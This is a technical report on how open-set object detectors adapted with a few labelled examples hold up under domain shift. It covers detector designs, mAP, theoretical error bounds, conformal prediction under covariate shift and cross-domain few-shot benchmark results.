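# Out-of-distribution robustness of open-set object detectors adapted with few examples

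## Open-set detectors, few-shot adaptation and the two domain shifts

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding and naming the objects in an image. A conventional detector can name only the classes on a fixed list, for which people have drawn boxes on thousands of training images. Developers train an open-set object detector on large collections of images and text, much of it from the web, and users can then ask it to find a new class by typing the class's name or supplying a few labelled pictures. This makes detection feasible for jobs with very little labelled data, such as counting scallops on a seabed or finding flaws in rolled steel.

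Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy on images unlike those used to train or adapt it. It matters in practice when a detector is adapted with a handful of examples from one place and then used in another, where nothing has been labelled.

### What a detector outputs, and how to grade it

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score used to rank the boxes. A predicted box usually counts as correctly placed if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box meets a set threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their IoU is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.7.

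Average precision (AP) then grades the whole list for one class. Suppose the test images contain four scallops and the detector returns five boxes labelled "scallop". Sorted by confidence, they look like this:

| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.85 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.71 | yes | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
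| 5 | 0.33 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real scallops found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall, so the area is ¼ × (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) = 0.604, or 60.4 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The fourth scallop, which the detector missed, adds nothing. (Most evaluation code first replaces each precision with the highest value reached at the same or any greater recall. Here that turns the 2/3 into 3/4 and the AP into 62.5.)

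Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) gives the two common versions. One uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, and the other averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box above counts as correct at four of those ten, so imprecise boxes lower the second score even when the detector has found every animal. Both versions use the order of the confidences, not their values, so halving every confidence leaves the mAP unchanged, although a user with a cut-off of 0.5 would lose most of the detections.

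### How an open-set detector scores a region

A conventional detector assigns classes with a fixed table of weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, write this step as S = OWᵀ. An image encoder produces N candidate regions, each described by a d-dimensional vector, and these vectors form the rows of O. Each row of W is a learned vector for one class. S contains the score of every region for every class, and a second head predicts box coordinates from the same region vectors. The detector therefore cannot output a class that has no row in W.

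GLIP, built by Li and colleagues, replaces W with a matrix P that a language model computes from the user's words, so that S = OPᵀ. The user types the class names, separated by full stops. The language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, and the detector takes the dot product of every region with every piece. It then averages over the pieces of a name to get the probability for that class. Typing a new word adds a new row to P without any training. Before the final product, attention layers also pass information between the image and text encoders, so the vector for a region depends partly on what the user typed.

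Grounding DINO (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) mixes image and text at more points. Its image encoder typically yields more than 10,000 image vectors, and its text encoder fewer than 256 text vectors. The detector ranks the image vectors by their largest dot product with any text vector and keeps the top 900. Six decoder layers then refine these candidates, attending to both the image and the text. A final dot product with the text vectors gives the class scores.

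OWL-ViT processes images and text separately until the final scoring step. In *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) encode each class name separately and predict one box from each output vector of the image encoder. *Video OWL-ViT* (2023), which extends the model to video, describes the score as the inner product of the class-name vector and the image output vector, scaled and shifted by learned constants. Because the image processing does not depend on the text, a user can replace the vector of a class name with that of an example image. Minderer and colleagues recommend this for objects that are hard to describe in words, such as specialised technical parts.

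YOLO-World and Detic are both text-prompted detectors. YOLO-World adds region-to-text matching to YOLO, a line of fast convolutional detectors. Detic compares regions with the text vectors of class names and with one all-zero vector that represents "background".

DE-ViT uses no text. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection via Enhanced Open-Set Object Detector*, describe how it works. A large pretrained image model, DINOv2, converts each labelled example into a feature vector. For each class c, the detector averages the K example vectors into a prototype, p_c = (1/K) Σ f(x_c,k). It then proposes regions in the new image, computes their features with the same model, and compares each region with each prototype and with stored vectors for background. Labelling the examples can take little work. Zhang, Wang and Boularias (2023), in *Detect Everything with Few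 Examples*, found that prototypes built from plain boxes did almost exactly as well as those built from careful outlines, even with five examples per class.

The training data differ a good deal in size and kind. Of the datasets in the table, COCO is a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, LVIS has more than a thousand classes, many of them rare, and Objects365 is a larger set that covers nearly all of COCO's classes.

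| Detector | Class given as | Training data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP (large) | text | 3 million human-annotated and 24 million web image-text pairs; an earlier model drew the boxes for the web pairs | Li and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO | text | Objects365 (about 600,000 images for the small model, 1.7 million for the large), phrase-grounding data and, in some versions, captions; the large model adds OpenImages and, in one version, COCO | Liu and colleagues |
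| OWL-ViT | text or image | 3.6 billion image-text pairs, or the public image-text model CLIP; then about 2 million images with boxes | Minderer and colleagues |
| YOLO-World | text | detection, phrase-grounding and image-text data | Chhipa and colleagues |
| Detic | text | images with boxes, plus images with only a whole-image label, which train the classification head alone | Minderer and colleagues |
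| DE-ViT | example images | DINOv2 features; the version in Fu and colleagues' tests learned detection on COCO | Fu and colleagues |

### Two meanings of "open-set"

Liu and colleagues call a detector "open-set" if it can look for any class the user names, and they treat "open-vocabulary" and "open-world" as synonyms. Fu and colleagues extend the term to detectors that look for classes shown in example images. In an older use, from 2013 recognition research, "open-set" refers to the ability to recognize that an object belongs to none of the known classes and reject it. This report uses the first meaning from here on.

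A detector can detect the classes a user requests without being able to reject other objects, because it assigns each region to the requested class with the highest similarity. If the user asks for scallops and sea urchins, a sea star will still be closer to one of the two. The detector leaves it out of the results only if its score is low or a background vector happens to match it better.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how often these safeguards fail. They ran seven text-prompted detectors, including Detic, on 4,952 COCO images. They ran each image twice, first with a prompt listing all 80 classes, then with a prompt listing only the classes absent from that image, so that every detection in the second run was an error. The detectors produced between roughly 100,000 and 1.5 million errors, or about 20 to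 300 per image.

Those counts need care because Miller and colleagues set no minimum confidence, and Detic's total of 495,200 is exactly 100 per image, which looks like a limit on the number of boxes it can return. How well confidence separates errors from correct detections matters more than the counts, and it separates them poorly. When the cut-off was low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the remaining detections were correct, depending on the detector. A cut-off high enough for 95% precision kept only 16.3% to 48.5% of the correct detections.

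One remedy is to add dummy classes to which the detector can assign unknown objects. This worked tolerably for OV-DETR, where adding 100 random nonsense words cut errors from about 1.49 million to 239,000 and lowered mAP from 43.0 to 40.1. For Detic, adding five random vectors removed nearly all the errors but lowered mAP from 39.1 to 30.6, and adding 100 removed almost all detections, including correct ones.

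A high mAP does not mean that a detector separates correct detections from errors well, either. ViLD had the highest mAP of the seven detectors tested and the worst separation. Grounding DINO, GLIP and OWL-ViT were not tested, so the exact figures do not carry over to them. However, they also score a region by its match with the requested names, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Grounding DINO sometimes reports objects that are not there. These results all come from ordinary photographs, with no change of domain.

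### Few-shot and zero-shot use

The standard test of few-shot detection is the N-way K-shot protocol, where N is the number of classes in the new task and K is the number of labelled instances of each class, usually 1, 5 or 10. These N × K labelled instances form the support set, which the developer may use for adaptation. The remaining images form the query set, on which the tester computes mAP. When the new task comes from a domain unlike the training data, the problem is called cross-domain few-shot object detection (CD-FSOD). Fu and colleagues formally require that the source and target datasets share no classes and that their image distributions differ.

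Few-shot benchmarks differ in what K counts. Fu and colleagues sample exactly K instances per class. An earlier benchmark, MoFSOD, samples K images per class, however many objects each contains, so its "10-shot" detector may have had far more than ten boxes per class. Sampling instances can leave other objects in the same images unlabelled. UODD, an underwater dataset in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, has three classes and 3,218 boxes on 506 images, more than six per image. Its 10-shot support set has only 30 boxes, and an image chosen for one labelled urchin may well show several unlabelled ones.

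Qiu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* that the winning team of a public competition found unlabelled objects in all three test datasets. Training penalises the detector for correctly finding these objects. The team therefore had the detector label its own training images at intervals and added those labels to the training set.

In zero-shot use, the detector gets only class names or descriptions and no labelled examples of the task. Authors differ on what else the term requires. Liu and colleagues call a test zero-shot if the detector was not trained on the test dataset's training split. By that standard, a detector trained on Objects365 is zero-shot on COCO, although its training data included almost every COCO class. Minderer and colleagues use the term only for classes that had no boxed instances in the training data. This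 stricter condition is hard to check for models trained on web data, and Qiu and colleagues concede that they could not rule out overlap between pretraining and test classes in their competition's main track.

### Ways to adapt a detector

The lightest adaptation changes no weights. The user either averages features of the example images into prototypes, as in DE-ViT, or queries the detector with an image vector instead of a class name, as in OWL-ViT.

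Prompt tuning keeps the model as it is and trains only the vectors that represent the prompt, so the labelled examples in effect improve the representation of the word "scallop". Li and colleagues found that this matched full fine-tuning for GLIP but worked far less well for detectors that combine image and text only at the last step.

Other methods do change the weights. Head tuning trains the parts that output classes and boxes and freezes the image encoder beneath them. A low-rank update freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, or all except those in the text encoder.

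With only a few dozen boxes to train on, researchers must choose how much of the detector to update. Fu and colleagues tried several options on DE-ViT with ten examples per class. Tuning the two heads, 7.9 million weights, raised the average mAP over six datasets from 5.9 to 25.2. When they also trained DINOv2, some 304 million weights, in CD-ViTO, their version of DE-ViT with extra modules, performance collapsed, with mAP on an insect and spider dataset falling from 58.8 to 0.3. Such extensive training does not always fail. The winning team in Qiu and colleagues' competition first trained every part of Grounding DINO except the text encoder, then froze most of it for a second round. The two cases differ in both detector and training recipe, so they do not show which of these explains the different results.

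### The first shift and the second

Suppose a survey team labels the animals in ten images from a sandy bay, uses them to adapt a web-pretrained detector, and then runs the detector on a rocky reef elsewhere. This involves two domain shifts. The first is from the web photographs to the bay, which is the adaptation domain. The second is from the bay to the reef, which is the deployment domain.

The first shift can be large on its own. Liu and colleagues tested a small Grounding DINO zero-shot on 35 datasets. It reached 71.9 mAP on pictures of rabbits, 18.8 on an aquarium set and 1.3 on a set from brackish water. Such gaps come partly from unfamiliar scenery and partly from unfamiliar class names. The detector scored 0.3 on a set of plant diseases, which Liu and colleagues attributed to class names such as "Tomato leaf mosaic virus" that hardly occur in the training data. Labelled examples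 help with both problems because they show the detector what the class looks like in that domain.

The sources of a benchmark's examples and test images determine what it measures. The notation m(A→B) means the mAP of a detector adapted with examples from A and tested on images from B. The K-shot protocol splits one target dataset into a support set and a query set, so its score is m(bay→bay). This score includes the first shift because the pretraining data come from outside the bay. But it uses no reef images, so it doesn't measure m(bay→reef), which the team on the reef needs. Two adapted detectors can have the same m(bay→bay) even if one has learned to detect the outline of a scallop and the other a pale disc on yellow sand.

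Collecting a test set on the reef would supply that number, but the fall from m(bay→bay) to m(bay→reef) would still have two possible causes. Scallops may simply be harder to find on the reef, or the examples may have come from the wrong place. Adapting a second detector with reef examples separates the two effects. If, to use invented figures, m(bay→bay) is 20, m(bay→reef) is 12 and m(reef→reef) is 14, then six of the eight lost points reflect the difficulty of the reef and two reflect the origin of the examples. Zero-shot use has no adaptation domain, so the only shift is from the pretraining data to the place of use. Zero-shot tests often report effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

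A single dataset can cover several places. DeepFish, another of Fu and colleagues' target datasets, contains images from different natural habitats, and a support set of ten fish could easily miss some of them. The query set may then include a little of the second shift. But which habitats are missing depends on which fish happen to be sampled, and a single mAP over the whole query set averages the familiar habitats together with the missing ones. Scoring them separately would require recording where each image came from and keeping some sites entirely out of the support set.

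## Theory: what a few labelled examples can guarantee about a new domain

A survey team with labelled scallops from the bay but none from the reef cannot measure how well its detector works on the reef. It can still put an upper limit on the errors there by assuming something about how the two places differ. The limits derived first apply to the miss rate, the share of objects that the detector fails to find at a fixed confidence cut-off. They do not apply to mAP, because mAP depends on how all the boxes in a test set rank against one another rather than being an average over objects.

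### The change-of-measure bound

Call the adaptation domain site A and the deployment domain site B, and sort the objects at both into conditions, such as "half buried" or "in murky water". Let a(c) be the share of site A's objects in condition c, b(c) the share at site B, and r(c) the detector's miss rate in that condition. If r(c) is the same at both sites, the overall miss rates are

R_A = Σ a(c) r(c) and R_B = Σ b(c) r(c).

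Now suppose that no condition is more than M times as frequent at B as at A. Then b(c) ≤ M a(c) for every c, and

R_B ≤ Σ M a(c) r(c) = M R_A.

A second version of the bound adds a term to R_A instead of multiplying it. The difference R_B − R_A equals Σ (b(c) − a(c)) r(c). Since r(c) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the detector misses everything in the conditions that are more common at B and nothing in the others. It then equals the total-variation distance TV(A,B), which is the sum of the increases in share from A to B. Therefore R_B ≤ R_A + TV(A,B).

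Suppose that sponges cover 1% of the scallops at site A, the bay, and 30% of those at site B, the reef.

| | Share at A | Share at B | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrusted scallops | 1% | 30% | 60% |
| Clean scallops | 99% | 70% | 0.2% |

The miss rate at A is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.8%. At B it is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 0.2% = 18%. M is 30, so the first bound gives 24%. The total-variation distance is 0.29, so the second gives 30%. The first is fairly close to the true 18% because three quarters of the misses at A involve encrusted scallops, the group whose share grows thirtyfold. For a worse detector, with a miss rate of 5% at A, the first bound would be a useless 150% and the second 34%.

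Both bounds hold for any detector, regardless of its training, but they depend on r(c) staying the same. If the sponges on the reef are thicker and the detector misses 80% of the encrusted scallops there, its miss rate at B is 24.1%, just above the limit of 23.9%. Splitting "encrusted" into finer grades would make the assumption more plausible but would also raise M, which becomes infinite if a grade occurs at B but never at A.

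Statisticians call the assumption covariate shift when they apply it to single inputs. The mix of images changes, but the correct answer for any given image does not. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, also assume overlap, meaning that everything found at B can also occur at A. They call both assumptions strong and note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

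### What ten examples can show

Since 1% of the bay's scallops are encrusted, a random draw of ten contains no encrusted ones with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The team will therefore usually adapt its detector without an example of the case that causes nearly all the misses on the reef. The detector may have learned about encrusted shells from its web data, but the team cannot tell from ten clean scallops whether it did. The team would need 299 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one encrusted scallop.

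The same arithmetic limits what a test can establish. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that a detector finds all of n independent test objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does find them all, the team can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The last column below multiplies this limit by M = 30, which assumes the team knows M exactly.

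| Objects tested at A, none missed | Limit on miss rate at A | Limit on miss rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | none |
| 59 | 5% | none |
| 299 | 1% | 30% |
| 898 | 0.33% | 10% |

Testing on the reef itself needs far fewer labelled scallops. Finding all of 29 reef scallops is enough for the 10% limit, and the team needs no assumption about M. A small test at the wrong site is also easy to pass. The detector in the example would find all of ten scallops 92% of the time in the bay, but only 14% of the time on the reef.

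These limits don't apply to the examples the team used for adaptation, because the detector has been fitted to them. DE-ViT, for example, compares regions with a prototype, which is the average of the example features. With one example per class, the prototype is that example's feature vector, so the example matches it perfectly whatever the detector does with other scallops. A team with ten labels could adapt with five and test with the other five, but five successes only limit the miss rate to 45%. Few-shot benchmarks avoid this problem by testing on a large labelled query set, which such a team does not have.

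The formula also requires the test objects to be independent. Six scallops in one photograph share the same water, light and camera angle, so 299 scallops from 50 photographs support a weaker conclusion than 299 from separate dives.

### The Ben-David bound

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) drop the assumption that the correct answers stay the same. They consider binary classifiers trained in a source domain with plentiful labels and used in a target domain with few or none. Their first theorem resembles the total-variation bound above, but with twice the distance and an extra term for differences in the correct answers. They want a better bound because nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample when the distributions are arbitrary, and because it counts every difference between the domains, including those that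 wouldn't affect the output of any classifier under consideration.

Their main bound considers only a chosen class H of classifiers. For any classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of h in the target and source domains.
- d_HΔH(S,T) measures how differently the two domains look to the class. Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
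- λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the single classifier in H for which that sum is smallest.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

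The divergence does not depend on labels, so researchers can estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to distinguish unlabelled source and target images. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the domains are. λ, however, depends on target labels. If objects that look the same are labelled "scallop" in the bay and "empty shell" on the reef, λ is large, but unlabelled footage cannot show this.

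For a neural network the bound is usually too loose to use. A flexible class will contain two classifiers that agree on sand and disagree on rock, which makes ½ d_HΔH about 1. A bound of 1 is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Estimating the divergence from samples loosens the bound further. With m′ unlabelled images from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. This term alone is 5.6 for d = 1,000, m′ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and networks have much larger VC dimensions.

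Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds of this kind. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They then mixed datasets of digit images and of chest X-rays so that covariate shift and overlap held by design and the largest density ratio, which plays the role of M, was about 11. The four bounds they evaluated on these mixtures were all above 1.

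What rescued some of them was a change in how the data were used. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one epoch on part of the labelled data, took the result as a starting point, and charged the bound only for how far later training moved the weights. The tightest version that needed no target labels was a finite-sample relative of the change-of-measure bound:

ε_T ≤ (1/γ) × (reweighted source error) + M (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

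KL measures how far the weights moved, m is the number of labelled source images used to evaluate the bound, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The X-ray task had about 246,000 labelled source images. With m = 10, M = 30 and δ = 0.05, the last term is at least 18 even if the weights do not move.

Unlabelled target images do not easily make up for missing labels. A popular approach trains features that look alike in both domains, which shrinks the divergence, but *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on the joint error λ for any method of this type. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose that 80% of the shells in the bay are scallops, compared with 20% of those on the reef. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both sites, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of shells as scallops at both, so its error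 rates at the two sites must add up to at least 60%.

Another idea is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues) proves that this weighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the two look identical in the data available for training. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

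The theory is even harder to apply to detection. The proof relies on a triangle inequality, under which h must agree with the truth if h agrees with h* and h* agrees with the truth. Matching boxes by IoU breaks this rule. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels that sit 20 pixels apart match at a threshold of 0.5, as in the earlier IoU example. A third box, another 20 pixels to the right, matches the second but not the first, because its IoU with the first is only 0.43. A detector also returns a list of variable length, so it can miss some objects and report others that aren't there in the same image, which a single yes-or-no error does not capture.

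A detector with a loose bound may still work in the new domain, because these theorems cover the worst case. In experiments, accuracy under shift often rises roughly in line with accuracy without shift, but the theorems do not justify assuming that this will happen at a team's own site.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids most of these difficulties by treating the detector as a black box. It uses a separate set of labelled objects, the calibration set, to choose how conservative the output must be.

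To choose a confidence cut-off, for example, the team runs the adapted detector on n calibration scallops. Each scallop's score is 1 minus the highest confidence among the boxes that correctly find it, so a high score means the detector nearly missed that scallop. For a permitted miss rate α, the team sorts the scores from low to high, takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and then keeps every box whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. With ten scallops and α = 0.1, the team takes the tenth score, so the cut-off is the lowest of the ten confidences.

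The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration objects and the new scallop is equally likely. The new scallop's score is then equally likely to fall at any of n + 1 positions, so it falls at or below the chosen position with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any detector. The chosen position cannot exceed n, so a 90% guarantee needs at least 9 calibration objects, a 95% guarantee at least 19, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

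Box positions need more labelled objects or a cruder margin. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, calibrate each of the four box coordinates separately and allow each a quarter of the total error. With ten objects, this method cannot guarantee more than 64% coverage of whole boxes. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates each class separately, which leaves only K objects per class in a K-shot task. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 per class for stable thresholds.

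The guarantee covers only the errors that the method counts. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) adds a margin around each predicted box so that the box contains the whole signal. This raised the share of detected signals fully inside their boxes from 10.6% to 92.1%, against a target of 90%, but the margins do not help with signals that the detector misses.

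Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore calibrate the confidence cut-off first, then the box margins and the sets of possible classes. Their method chooses the least cautious setting for which (total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) is at most α, where B is the worst loss that one more image could cause. Some of their losses for the first step are weak. One requires only that the detector keep at least as many boxes as there are objects, so in an image of three scallops, three boxes on bare rock would satisfy it.

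*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a stricter test on COCO images, requiring at least one retained box of the correct class to cover a set fraction of each object. Adding boxes never makes this test harder to pass, so a low miss rate brings false alarms. Miller and colleagues' results suggest how common these can be. At cut-offs that kept 95% of correct detections, most of the retained boxes were errors.

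The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) explains that the coverage from any one set follows a Beta distribution, which narrows as n grows. In its experiments with 200 calibration samples, coverage was close to the target. With ten objects and the cut-off at the lowest confidence, coverage averages 91%, but one calibration set in twenty gives less than 74%, which corresponds to the 26% limit in the table.

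### Conformal guarantees under the two shifts

The first shift, from pretraining data to the adaptation domain, does not invalidate the guarantee. Andéol and colleagues note that calibration and test data may differ in distribution from the training data, as long as they match each other. After the second shift, they no longer match. In the two-site example, the detector finds 99.2% of scallops at A, so a large calibration set from A would confirm that its cut-off meets a 99% target, but with the same cut-off it finds 82% at B.

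Some experiments described as tests under shift involve only the first kind of shift. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD, a driving dataset, and evaluated it on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The conformal boxes contained the true ones 69% to 72% of the time, above the guaranteed 60%. They also drew about 3,900 calibration boxes from CODA, so the calibration and test data still matched, although they present CODA as an illustration of what happens when exchangeability fails. The shift left coverage intact but made the output less useful, because the margins corrected fewer badly placed boxes than on BDD. To test the second kind of shift, they would have had to calibrate on BDD and evaluate on CODA.

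*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports such a failure for classification. On CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, coverage met its target on test data from the same distribution but fell short under domain shift. It also failed on the original images when the class proportions changed.

A confidence cut-off is particularly vulnerable to domain shift because the same score can correspond to a different chance of being correct at different sites. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of cross-domain detection, notes that detectors under shift may give high scores to wrong boxes or low scores to correct ones, and that the extent varies with class and object size. This can happen even when a method has aligned the features of the two domains.

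### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair that takes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. It weights each calibration object by the likelihood ratio w, which is how much more common such an input is in deployment than in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that for this to restore coverage, the correct answer for a given input must not change, and the calibration data must be able to contain every kind of input found in deployment. The team must also know w. The change-of-measure bound makes the same assumptions, and its M is the largest value of w.

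*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the algorithm. Each calibration object gets the share w(X_i)/(Σ w(X_j) + w(x)), where x is the new input, and x gets the remaining share and a score of infinity. If the calibration objects' shares add up to less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the method excludes nothing.

In the two-site example, an encrusted scallop has a weight of 30 and a clean one a weight of 0.71. Suppose the team calibrates with ten scallops from the bay, all of them clean, and then meets an encrusted one on the reef. The calibration scallops make up 7.1/(7.1 + 30), or 19%, of the total weight. A 90% guarantee requires them to make up at least 90%, so the team must keep every box the detector proposes. The threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 270, which takes about 270 labelled scallops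 because the weights average 1 in the bay.

Even with a finite threshold, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size and make coverage more variable, according to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024). The usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 105 for the 1,000 scallops from the bay. However, the largest ratio alone can exaggerate the loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group has a ratio of about 21 and everything else has a ratio of 0.99. A bound that scales with the maximum ratio in effect divides the size of the calibration set by about 21, even though nearly all the data have weights close to 1.

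In practice the team must estimate w. *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images* (2024) describes the standard method, which trains a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs and converts its output into a ratio. According to the paper, this takes too much computation for raw three-dimensional scans. The method also fails if the classifier can perfectly separate photographs of a bay from those of a reef by the seabed, because the two sites then do not overlap in the sense that the theorem requires, and no finite weights exist. The team would have to compute the weights from features that do not depend on the seabed and hope that the detector's output does not depend on it either.

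*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives upper bounds on the loss of coverage from distances between the two distributions, then uses unlabelled data to choose weights that make those bounds small. This reduced the loss considerably across a range of shifts in its experiments, but that is weaker than a guarantee of full coverage. Changed class proportions are easier to handle, because *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that likelihood-ratio weights also work there, and a team may know the proportions from earlier surveys.

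Nine labelled scallops from the reef would also be enough to set a 90% conformal threshold, provided the detector proposes a correct box for each. Setting it this way would require no weights and no assumption about how the reef resembles the bay.

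## Benchmark experiments with detectors trained on a fixed source dataset

Most of the evidence on few-shot adaptation comes from benchmarks rather than theory. One group of benchmarks uses COCO as the fixed source dataset. Every detector learns to draw boxes on COCO and then follows the K-shot protocol on a target dataset. The score is m(target→target) in the earlier notation, so it measures the first shift and very little of the second.

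### The benchmarks of 2022

Before 2022, researchers usually tested few-shot detection within a single dataset. They trained a detector on 60 of COCO's 80 classes and gave it a few examples of each of the other 20, so the new classes appeared in the same kind of photograph as the old ones. Xiong (2022), in *CD-FSOD*, kept COCO as the source but took the new classes from three other datasets: ArTaxOr (insects, spiders and other arthropods), UODD (underwater images of sea urchins, sea cucumbers and scallops) and DIOR (aerial images of objects such as aeroplanes, ships and golf courses).

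Specialised few-shot methods performed almost no better there than the simplest approach, fine-tuning an ordinary detector on the examples. Plain fine-tuning averaged 11.2 mAP over the three datasets and over 1, 5 and 10 shots. Three meta-learning methods, which train on many simulated few-shot tasks before the real one, averaged 10.2 to 10.6. The best of the specialised fine-tuning methods reached 11.8. Several of these methods normally freeze part of the network to prevent overfitting, but Xiong found that freezing lowered the scores of each of the six by 1.2 to 4.7 points on average.

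Xiong's own method, Distill-cdfsod, averaged 13.8. It trains two copies of the detector, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the labelled boxes and from boxes the teacher predicts on the same images. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which smooths out the student's overfitting at any one step.

Xiong also ranked the target datasets by their similarity to COCO. ArTaxOr was ranked most similar because it consists of natural photographs, and DIOR least similar because aerial images have no perspective. Yet every method scored highest on DIOR at every number of shots.

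The second benchmark of that year, MoFSOD, covers ten domains, including drone footage, luggage X-rays, company logos and Oktoberfest food. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Object Detection on a Multi-Domain Benchmark*, repeated each experiment with ten random draws of examples. They scored boxes only at an IoU of 0.5, so their scores are higher than Xiong's and not comparable with them. At 5 shots, tuning only the last layer gave an average of 32.0, tuning the detection head 43.9, and tuning the whole network 46.1. On domains similar to COCO, last-layer tuning did better than whole-network tuning, scoring 48.3 against 45.3 on street scenes from KITTI and 71.7 against 63.3 on camera-trap photographs of animals.

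Lee and colleagues tried to quantify how far each dataset is from COCO. They ran a COCO-trained detector on each dataset, ignored its class labels, and measured the share of objects for which it proposed no box. This share had a correlation of −0.43 with the 5-shot score, which accounts for 18% of the variation. With only ten datasets, a correlation must be at least about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the measure is at best a weak guide to how well a detector will adapt.

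Pretraining on a combined set of 2 million images gave a score of 49.6 at 5 shots, slightly below the 49.9 from pretraining on COCO's 117,000 images. Initializing the classifier with CLIP's text embeddings raised the score of a detector pretrained on LVIS from 48.7 to 52.0. This initialization did not help on the Oktoberfest dataset, whose class names are German.

### Six targets and the 2024 results

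Fu and colleagues kept Xiong's three targets and added DeepFish, Clipart1k (cartoon drawings of everyday objects) and NEU-DET (six kinds of defect in hot-rolled steel). These six datasets became the standard test, and the organisers of the NTIRE 2025 challenge used them as validation sets. The table gives mAP with ten examples per class. Detic without fine-tuning uses only the class names, and ViTDet is a conventional detector built on a vision transformer.

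| Method | Average | ArTaxOr | Clipart1k | DIOR | DeepFish | NEU-DET | UODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 2.2 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Detic, fine-tuned | 16.5 | 12.0 | 22.3 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| DE-ViT | 5.9 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| DE-ViT, fine-tuned | 25.2 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
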